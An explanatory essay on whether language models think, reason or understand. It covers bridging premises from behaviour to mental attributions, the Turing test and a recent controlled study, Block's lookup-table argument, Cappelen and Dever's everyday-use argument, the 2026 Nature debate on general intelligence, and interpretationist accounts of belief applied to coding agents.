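# Do machines think, reason or understand? The assumptions behind the claims and the arguments over them

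## What is claimed when a machine is said to think

Philosophers have long asked whether a machine can think. In 1637, René Descartes argued that someone might build a machine that utters words, but that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins its survey of the field with that passage, since language models now appear to do what Descartes ruled out. A language model is a neural network (a large web of simple numerical units) that developers train to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, and usually train further to hold conversations or carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Many people who build or use these systems say that the systems think, reason, understand and believe things. Others who know the systems just as well deny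 it, and the two groups often agree about nearly everything the systems do.

Claims such as "The model proved the theorem, so it reasons" became common in 2026. In May of that year, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat plane. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements built from a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that the model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than the grid, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the construction and wrote it up, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*.

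The evidence here is that a model produced a correct proof of something nobody had proved before. The attribution, the statement that a system has some mental state or ability, is that the model reasons. Getting from the evidence to the attribution requires a bridging premise, in this case perhaps "anything that can produce a new and correct proof reasons". People seldom state this premise, but the mathematician who wrote the Indian Express column comes close. Three years earlier, the mathematician had assumed that language models could retrieve existing information but were incapable of original mathematical thinking, and the results overturned that assumption. This change of mind is sensible if original thinking consists of producing original results, or if original results are only very good evidence of it. These are different premises, and the mathematician does not choose between them.

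The evidence for such claims can also need clarifying. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Saying "Claude proved it" leaves out Alpöge's part. In the announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work to the right setting, after which Claude went far ahead. OpenAI's results of October 2026 are a better starting point for an argument from proofs to reasoning, because they involved less human steering. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from one prompt each, and produced 722 manuscripts, of which OpenAI withdrew three.

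### One theorem, three verdicts

Suppose everyone accepts the evidence. Someone who holds that behaviour is enough for reasoning would conclude that the model reasons. A single proof might not justify that conclusion, because what counts is what the system would do across many problems, but several hundred results in different fields give it strong support. Only more behaviour could change this person's mind. For example, if the model failed when the same problems were trivially reworded, that would be a reason to withdraw the conclusion.

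Someone else may hold that reasoning requires the right internal organisation. Each step must arise from earlier ones in a suitable way, through procedures that work on any subject, and matching stored examples well is not enough. On this premise the disproof is a strong clue that the machine reasons, since it is hard to see how looking up old proofs could yield a new one. The answer is still only "perhaps", and a firmer one would require studying the network's internal workings.

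Some people think that only a certain kind of being can reason, such as one that is conscious, is alive or has aims of its own. On this view, if a language model is none of these, it does not reason, and proving the theorem makes no difference. Proving a harder theorem would make no difference either, unless finding proofs is itself a sign of consciousness or life, which would take a separate argument. Millière and Buckner describe one position that might support this view, biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on the fine-grained workings of living, metabolising systems. But this position is about consciousness, so it applies to reasoning only if we also assume that whatever reasons must be conscious.

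Millière and Buckner think that such background assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated, decide which evidence counts as relevant and how to read it. This would explain why informed people can study the same system and reach opposite conclusions. For example, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the attribution of human-like reasoning "insufficiently supported", citing weaknesses in robustness and in transfer to new kinds of task, along with theoretical arguments that reasoning needs a body and a social setting. The Indian Express columnist was looking at solved problems. The two sets of evidence do not contradict each other. Weighing one against the other requires deciding whether robustness is part of what reasoning is or only part of doing it well, and whether a body matters at all, which more theorems would not settle.

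The premises can still be disputed, and one useful check is to apply them to people. People also do worse on a logic problem when its content misleads them, so if that weakness rules out reasoning, no person can reason either.

### How a language model works

People who disagree about the mind can agree on most of the engineering. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it computes the probability that this token comes next, given the ones so far:

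P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1))

After "To be or not to", a language model might assign the highest probability to the token "be". The surrounding software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Repeating this can produce a whole sentence or a proof.

A neural network computes with two sets of numbers. The weights are the lasting strengths of the connections between its units, and the activations are the temporary values the units take on as the network processes a particular input. In the transformer, the dominant design, each token starts out as a generic list of numbers, which each layer revises using information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets information about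 "class" flow into the numbers for "it". Researchers examine this processing to find out whether the organisation is of the right sort.

Developers set a language model's weights through training rather than by hand. In pretraining, they run the network over text, often trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so a model that seems to learn during a conversation is using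 the text in its input or notes that the surrounding software has stored.

Developers further train many recent models to write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so a model can spread a long calculation over many steps, including calculations that a single pass through the network cannot complete. Calling this text a "reasoning trace" tends to presuppose that it records reasoning, which is a separate question. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) traces the usage to an influential paper called *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The body of that paper uses "reasoning" to mean the production of intermediate text and leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning, but the title states without qualification that the prompting elicits reasoning. When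 OpenAI credits the disproof of Erdős's conjecture to a "general-purpose reasoning model", then, the phrase identifies a type of product and is not evidence that the product reasons.

Finally, developers can turn a model into an agent. They wrap it in software that treats some of its output as commands (run this code, search for that phrase) and repeatedly feeds the results back in as new text. Lin points out that such a loop can work as a controller that makes decisions, even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. Those who conclude from the prediction alone that no such system could reason need a bridging premise, just as enthusiasts do.

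### The mental words, and some theories of mind

"Thinking" is the broadest of the disputed words. Roughly, to think is to have states that are about something and to work with them, whether to solve a problem or just to wonder. Reasoning is a kind of thinking that moves from some thoughts to others they support. To believe something is to take it to be true in a way that shapes what one says, does and concludes.

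Understanding is harder to define. Most uses of the word involve a grasp of how things are related that is good enough to explain them and to handle new cases. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes a stricter definition from Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, for whom understanding is causal knowledge about concepts, and concepts are internal mental models. People can agree that a model reasons and still disagree about whether it understands. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a reference that praises a colleague only for always being on time. A language model can infer that the writer thinks little of the colleague, but the paper describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether a model that can draw this inference understands what it reads.

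None of these definitions mentions consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. People keep their beliefs through dreamless sleep, and much human inference seems to happen without awareness. Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. That counts against machine thought only if thought requires consciousness, which some philosophers maintain.

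The bridging premises draw on some general theories of mind. Behaviourism is the view that having a mind is a matter of what a system does or would do. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so that a state in silicon could be a belief if it had the right causes and effects. Materialism and dualism concern what minds are made of. Materialists hold that the physical facts fix all the mental ones, and dualists hold that the mind, or some feature of it, is not physical.

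Neither materialism nor dualism by itself settles whether a machine could think. A materialist can deny it on the grounds that only living brains have the physical properties that thought requires, and a dualist can accept it by holding that a nonphysical mind comes along with the right organisation wherever it occurs. Descartes, though a dualist, offered a behavioural test.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

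Some arguments about whether machines reason may be only about what the word "reason" means. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to find out, starting with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

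Chalmers's general method is to ban the disputed word. The parties then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that would resolve at least part of the original dispute if they settled it. If they find one, they should argue about that. If they cannot, the dispute was very probably verbal. For questions of the form "What is X?", a shortcut is to label the two sides' definitions X-1 and X-2 and see what they still disagree about.

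Suppose an enthusiast says that the model behind the Erdős result reasons, and a sceptic says that it does not. Let "reasons-1" mean that a system produces valid chains of steps to new conclusions over a wide range of problems. Let "reasons-2" mean that it moves from some beliefs to a further one because it takes them to justify it, which is close to a condition on inference that the philosopher Paul Boghossian has proposed. The sceptic looks at the record and grants that the model reasons-1, which leaves the question of whether it reasons-2. If the enthusiast says that it doesn't, and that they never meant that it did, then the two agree about the model and disagreed only about the meaning of "reasons". If the enthusiast says that the model does have beliefs, and treats the earlier lines of a proof as grounds for the later ones, then they disagree about the model itself, and can pursue the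 disagreement by asking what it takes to have a belief.

The sceptic might also deny that the model reasons-1, arguing that it succeeds only on problems that resemble its training material. Experiments can provide evidence about that, but it is worth asking the sceptic beforehand whether success on thoroughly unfamiliar problems would change the verdict. If it would not, the two were not disagreeing about familiarity. For this reason, Chalmers insists that whether a question is verbal or substantive depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about.

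The Riemann hypothesis has set off a dispute of this sort over the word "proof". Alpöge published the argument as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede had already distinguished a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one in *After Math* (2026), and they apply the distinction to Alpöge's result in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A logical proof is a chain of steps that a machine can check, while an intelligible proof is an argument that mathematicians can grasp and share. The Lean code is a logical proof, and it establishes that the hypothesis is true. It is not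 yet an intelligible proof, because it is more than any human can digest, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Both sides can accept all of this and still disagree about what mathematics is for, a disagreement that the word "proof" mostly obscured.

Sometimes the word itself matters, as Chalmers allows, because a law or a contract depends on it or because it carries moral weight. Two academic publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, have policies stating that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin thinks they should ask instead which tasks are at issue and how reliably a given system performs them. That is good advice for an editor, but it means keeping reasons-1 and dropping reasons-2, and anyone who thinks that authorship requires reasons-2 will want an argument for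 dropping it.

Chalmers also recognises an exception to the method. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, even though the disagreements would still be real. "Reasons" has many related words that could replace it, but "conscious" may not. Two people could agree on everything a system does and on how it works inside, still disagree over whether there is anything it is like to be that system, and have no other words to express the disagreement.

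## Judging by what a system says and does

Descartes thought that no machine could hold a conversation because it would need too many parts. In the *Discourse on the Method* he imagined a machine that asks what you want when you touch it in one place, and cries out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he held that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and that in practice no machine could contain enough of them to match reason, which is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation. A machine might therefore do many things better than people and still fail at others. Conversation is a good way to reveal such failures because it can turn to any subject.

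This assumes that a machine needs a separate mechanism for each situation. Programmable computers made that assumption look doubtful, because a short program can handle endless inputs that nobody listed in advance. By 1950 it was worth asking what would follow if a machine did pass.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing started from the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, a Gallup poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in another room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the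 interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Most later versions drop the man and woman, and the interrogator has to say which of two players is human.

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to deserve discussion, and he did not present the game as an analysis of what thinking is. He also allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still imitate people poorly, so losing the game would prove little. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People often mistake this prediction for the pass mark.

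Turing answered several objections, including Ada Lovelace's that a machine can't originate anything. The most relevant here came from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard you could be sure that someone thinks only by being that person. We don't hold other people to that standard, but listen to what they say and politely assume that they think. The reply shows that behaviour must be some evidence of thought, since otherwise we would know nothing of each other's minds. But it doesn't show that behaviour is our only evidence, because we also know that other people have brains and childhoods much like our own.

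### Playing the game for real

The best-known early conversation program is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It looks for key words and ranks them. The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that ELIZA ranks "father" above "everybody", so it might answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It also turns "me" into "you", and if it finds no key word it may bring back something the user said earlier. The program is only about two hundred lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless wanted to talk to it in private and asked him to leave the room.

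Later programs did little better when judges suspected they might be talking to a machine. For years, programs competed for the Loebner Prize before a panel of expert judges, but the organisers never awarded the grand prize and closed the competition in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). That paper also describes a mass online test in which people talked to either a person or a language model, and recognised the model only 60% of the time. The task was harder because they couldn't compare the model with a person side by side.

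*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the first controlled test in which a machine passed the three-player version. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes and then said which was the person. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, which was included to check whether the interrogators were paying attention. GPT-4.5 and Llama received either minimal instructions or a prompt to act as a quiet 19-year-old who likes internet culture and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The table gives the share in which the interrogator picked the machine as the person.

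| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% |

Guessing would give a win rate of 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall, so interrogators picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual person. Companies have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones. ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of Turing's forecast among the Prolific participants, which is a reason to be wary of using that forecast as a pass mark.

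The result is weaker evidence of thought than it sounds. GPT-4.5 had the same weights, and so the same knowledge and reasoning ability, under both prompts. Yet its overall success rate was 36% with the minimal prompt and about twice that with the persona prompt, which told it not to show wide knowledge. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the better reasons for picking a player as human was that the player didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system is rather than directly testing its intelligence. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person each time. That is fair, but it takes fairly little reasoning to seem more human than a stranger during four minutes of small talk.

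### Block's lookup table

A stricter test would use better judges, longer conversations and harder questions. Block asks whether any such improvement could make good conversation amount to intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. He argues that a definition relying on human judges is hopeless, because whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible its judges are. Judges can also mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. So he repairs the behaviourist definition as generously as he can, first by supposing that someone has defined a sensible reply without circularity. He then requires sensible replies to anything the other party might have said, as well as to what they did say. Finally, he asks only for the capacity to reply, so that someone who is paralysed or has a motive for playing dumb still counts as intelligent.

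Block then describes a machine that meets the definition. Programmers write down every possible typed conversation of a fixed length, say an hour, in which one party's replies are all sensible. The judge types a remark, A. The machine searches the list for a conversation that opens with A and types the next line, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine finds a conversation that opens with A, B, C and types the line after that, continuing this way until the hour is up. The machine will make apt jokes about its own earlier remarks, and it would have done just as well if the judge had talked about something else. But it only finds matching openings and copies out the next line. Block concludes that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

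This is close to the machine Descartes had in mind, with a separate provision for every occasion, and Descartes was right that nobody could build it. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and the exchange is only 100 tokens long, or about 75 English words. The number of possible strings is

50,000^100 = (5 × 10^4)^100 ≈ 10^470

Most of those are gibberish, but excluding them doesn't help much. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, 10^100 strings would remain, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

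Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible. The behaviourist claimed to say what intelligence is, and one possible exception is enough to refute a claim of that kind. Anyone who objects that the machine doesn't really converse, because it only recites lines its programmers gave it, is appealing to how it produces its words, which Block says the behaviourist leaves out.

So good behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence as a matter of definition. It may be excellent evidence all the same. Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, write mainly about consciousness, but their reply to Block covers intelligence too. Science deals with what is physically possible, and if something gives prompt, sensible answers to nearly any question, we can be sure that it isn't looking them up in a complete table. They express the inference with Bayes' rule, where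 C is the mental ability and B is the behaviour:

P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B)

How confident you should be after seeing the behaviour depends on how confident you were before and on how much more likely the behaviour is if the system has the ability than if it doesn't. Someone who starts out 1% confident that a language model can reason should end up about 91% confident if they think its record is a thousand times more likely from a system that reasons than from one that doesn't. They should end up 2% confident if they think that training on human writing would produce much the same record either way, so that reasoning makes it only twice as likely. Block's table shows that the behaviour could occur without the ability, but that doesn't help in choosing between these two estimates of how much more likely the record is.

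Bayes' rule also shows a weakness in Turing's comparison with other people. Palminteri and Wu point out that we accept very little evidence that another person is conscious because we were already certain of it. They think we should demand more evidence for language models because they are physically so unlike us. Someone can therefore apply the same rule to people and machines and still require more evidence for a machine.

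Language models are not lookup tables of Block's kind. A model with a trillion weights has only 10^12 numbers to handle those 10^470 strings, so it can't store a separate reply to each. It has to work out most of its replies by reusing the same parts. One could in principle list its output for every input, but the list wouldn't describe how the model produces those outputs. Models do memorise some passages of their training text, and a particular answer may come from one of them. A model's size rules out a full table, but it doesn't show whether the model reasons when it produces its other answers.

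### Cappelen and Dever's argument from everyday use

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think philosophers have made all this harder than it is. They begin with what anyone can observe. Ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. Ask it to plan a weekend there and it makes suggestions. If you point out a mistake, it acknowledges the mistake and corrects itself. To these observations they add some links between mental abilities:

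- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how they combine.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers to various questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and what it knows it also believes.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, since saying something is an action. Whatever performs actions has intentions, and therefore goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.

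They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and reasoning. (They leave consciousness out of it.)

A critic could resist the argument at an early step, by granting that the model answered a question about Spain but denying that it knows anything about Spain. Cappelen and Dever reply that exams would then be pointless, because we find out what students know by seeing what they answer. They also say that without knowledge the model's run of correct answers would be an unexplained fluke. This second reply seems too quick, because the critic can point out that developers trained the model on text full of correct answers. But students learn from such text too, so the critic still has to say why training left the model with something less than knowledge.

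The argument looks like functionalism, or even behaviourism, but Cappelen and Dever deny that it is either. They are making a claim about evidence, whereas functionalism is a theory of what mental states are. They compare their evidence to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife. Jones might conceivably be innocent, but that bare possibility is no reason to doubt that he did it. In the same way, they say, Block's lookup-table machine shows only that conversation could mislead us about minds, which we already knew. To undermine the argument, a critic must find some feature that the lookup table lacks, argue that thought requires it, and then show that language models lack it too. The links in the argument are also evidential, so actions are strong evidence of intentions even if an action without an intention is possible. The argument doesn't depend on interpretationism either, the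 view that a system has beliefs if attributing them makes the best sense of its conduct.

This seems right about the form of the argument, but the argument starts from "it understands the question", which is already a mental description and the one that sceptics reject. Cappelen and Dever answer that enquiry normally starts this way. Biologists could find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog, and you can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by getting some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. Cappelen and Dever also deny that people are speaking loosely when they describe ChatGPT in mental terms. Someone who says that the fridge is angry today will take it back if you ask whether fridges can be angry, whereas someone who says that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and give you the details. These exchanges are invented,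 though, and a person might stand by "it told me" while meaning only that correct directions appeared on the screen.

A pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers in arithmetic. If "answering" means only producing the right output, nobody will dispute that ChatGPT answers questions, but inferring knowledge from answers would then mean that the calculator has knowledge too. If answering a question requires understanding it, the inference becomes plausible, but the sceptic has no reason to accept that ChatGPT answers questions.

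Cappelen and Dever have a back-up argument for readers who don't just see that ChatGPT understands them. They argue that people can tell things with minds from things without them, by their estimate well over 99% of the time. Hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has a mind, for example. Huge numbers of people, using this ability, judge that language models say and believe things. Cappelen and Dever conclude that there is a great deal of strong evidence that the models do.

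ELIZA is the obvious counterexample, and their answer to it is fairly good. They trust considered judgement, and ELIZA doesn't stand up to much consideration. In one transcript, a company vice-president who doesn't know he is typing to a program calls the conversation ridiculous after four of its replies. Jones and Bergen's experiment partly supports this answer. Interrogators who knew that one player was a machine rejected ELIZA in 77% of games. Many of those who chose it as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, which doesn't suggest that they found it intelligent.

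The more serious problem is that the 99% comes from a time when only people could keep up a long and sensible conversation. If we detected minds simply by responding to fluent conversation, we would have been right nearly every time, and would now be wrong about any fluent system without a mind. Cappelen and Dever see a version of this worry, and reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with bodies very unlike ours, which suggests we aren't just detecting human bodies. But most of those creatures talk, so the examples can't show whether we are just detecting talk.

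### The argument from performance in Nature

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (who did not co-write the Turing-test study) and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Their case relies less on everyday reactions and more on what the systems can do. They start from the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

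The four researchers grade the evidence in three levels, which Johnson sets out in an article for the university. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. In February the researchers placed the best models at the second level. The mathematics of the following months, up to Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, is the sort of evidence the third level requires.

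They openly state the bridging premise, which is Turing's. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that we credit other people with understanding based on their behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and that we should do the same for machines. No single test decides the matter, but the evidence accumulates. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. That is true, but the Bayesian calculation shows that requiring less evidence for people need not be unfair.

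Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous report, noticed that the researchers define intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it a human-centred bias when critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body. The researchers could avoid this inconsistency by claiming only that the models match people at tasks done in words and symbols, which would still be a remarkable result.

The published replies dispute the premise. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the response by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in *Nature*, argues that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they show people, and can then sort new ones, but nobody infers that pigeons reason flexibly. The paper also cites an experiment on judging whether news sources are reliable. Language models often reached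 the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

The experiment is a good reason not to trust a match in final answers. But it is an odd reason to distrust behaviour, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, in cases chosen to distinguish the two. The reply's remarks on mathematics have also dated quickly. It treats the models' proofs as isolated successes that mostly recombine existing techniques, but it was written before the Erdős disproof of May, the hundreds of results in October and the Riemann hypothesis. Someone can still hold that the process behind those results isn't reasoning, but can no longer support that view by pointing to a lack of results.

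Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who also commented at Daily Nous, criticizes the comparison with people. A quick look is normally enough to tell you that something in a grocery shop is fruit. It would not be enough if you learned that many people had spent years making fake fruit and that the shop might stock it. Engineers have likewise spent years getting language models to produce text like ours, so Maudlin thinks the usual inference from talk to intelligence fails for these models. The analogy is more convincing for small talk, which a system can pick up by imitation, than for a new proof, which developers could not have trained the model to copy. Maudlin would not accept this reply, since he thinks Block's table shows that no output could ever be enough by itself. But the table shows that output can't guarantee intelligence, and the *Nature* comment needs only the claim that output can make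 intelligence very likely.

Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April. Vannacci argues that we have no rival explanation when people behave intelligently, but we do for language models. We know that they work by statistically optimised prediction of tokens, and this explains what they do without appealing to understanding. On this view, showing that a machine is intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

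But knowing how developers train a network doesn't tell us what the trained network does when it produces a proof, and Vannacci grants that the steps are hard to retrace. Even a complete account of the steps wouldn't obviously rule out calling them reasoning. Cappelen and Dever point out that a van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil and also a work of art. And if a full explanation of the mechanism excluded intelligence, a full explanation of the brain would exclude human intelligence too. Vannacci has an answer to this. On his view, we got the concept of intelligence from the human mind, so nothing we learn about neurons could show that people lack it. But then the machine is ruled out because it wasn't among the original examples, and the same reasoning would rule out any intelligent creature we hadn't yet met.

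## Explaining conduct by beliefs and aims, and what it is that has them

The arguments so far treat behaviour as evidence of a mind. Interpretationists think that having beliefs and desires involves nothing beyond the behaviour itself. The view owes most to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson.

To take what Dennett called the intentional stance towards a system, we work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to find out, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. We could instead predict from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from how the system is built to work (the design stance). For Dennett, a system has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well and nothing else predicts it as well for the same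 effort. Davidson argued that we could not interpret anyone without assuming that they have beliefs and desires that mostly make sense. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, illustrates the point with aliens who have an advanced civilisation but no hunger, pain or emotions like ours. We might need new words for much of their psychology, but we could hardly recognise them as intelligent without treating them as believing and wanting things.

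Dennett's favourite example was a chess program. Suppose you attack its queen with a pawn. Predicting its reply from physics would mean tracking billions of transistors, and predicting it from the code would mean working through an enormous search by hand. But you can also reason that the program wants to win and believes its queen is in danger, so it will move the queen or take the pawn unless it has a better move, such as checkmate. This reasoning takes a few seconds and narrows perhaps thirty legal moves to a handful.

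The same method works on an AI agent that writes software. Suppose a user asks it to fix a program that prints the wrong date. The agent finds a file called "dates", but a colleague renames it "calendar" before the agent opens it. Because the agent believes that the code is in "dates", it will try to open that file and fail. Because it still wants to fix the program, it will then search for the missing code, correct it under the new name and run the tests. You could not have worked this out just from knowing that the model predicts tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) agree in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that it seems natural to describe coding agents as having beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to satisfy the user and an intention to follow the current plan, which the agent often writes out as a list.

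Dennett thought that when attributing beliefs predicts conduct well, it picks out real patterns rather than handy fictions. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule, and one arrangement of five squares, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. Saying "a glider is heading for the corner" is much shorter than listing every square at every step, and lets you predict nearly as much. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, say that by Dennett's test a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete listing. Beliefs pass this test if describing conduct in terms of them is much shorter than listing every movement and predicts nearly as much.

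The obvious objection to interpretationism is that it makes having beliefs independent of what goes on inside the system. Block's lookup table would be as easy to interpret as a person, so on this view it would have beliefs if anyone could build it. An interpretationist can accept that conclusion, or can give up the simple version of the view by adding a condition about the system's internal workings.

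### Quasi-beliefs

We can use the method without accepting the theory. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that language models are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of a system that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he says that most philosophers don't think such interpretability is enough for belief. Two people who disagree about that can still agree that a coding agent quasi-believes its tests have passed, and discuss what it will do next. People have quasi-beliefs too, so calling something a quasi-belief doesn't imply that it isn't a real belief.

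Chalmers admits that it is easy for a system to count as having quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map counts, because it behaves as if it believes that the flat has a certain shape and wants to cover the floor. Congdon thinks the notion applies too easily to be much help. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about you, yet a language model seems different in kind from ELIZA, and someone eventually has to say whether its quasi-beliefs are beliefs. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita makes a related complaint about interpretationism itself, that it attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

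The complaint is a bigger problem for interpretationism than for Chalmers, who never said that having quasi-beliefs settles whether a system has beliefs. But interpretationists can answer it in ELIZA's case by requiring a mental description to predict behaviour better than its rivals do. ELIZA fails that test, because its keyword rules predict its replies exactly, whereas "it wants to know more about you" predicts only that it will ask you something. The vacuum cleaner is a harder case, because its map and its task are the best guide to where it will go. An interpretationist has to say that the vacuum cleaner has a few very simple beliefs, or find something that beliefs require and it lacks.

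### Whether the conduct is stable enough

Language models might also fail the interpretationist's test if their behaviour is too disorganised. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that the models represent the world internally. But they think having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and they are much less sure that the models have these.

Goldstein and Levinstein address the worry that producing text is too limited a way to act. They reply that a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires, and that some language models now control robots. They also cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split some money with a receiver and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had earlier played the receiver. GPT-4's offers did not change, but it tended to demand less as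 the receiver if it had earlier been the proposer. This is at least a hint that the models adjust their strategies to experience. Coding agents give better evidence because they carry out much longer plans.

Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, it has no memory of earlier sessions, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from different training stages and instructions, with no clear ranking among them. The first two don't seem very serious. An employee who takes on a project because the boss asked still wants to finish it, and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs. The patchwork matters more, because there may be no single set of aims to attribute.

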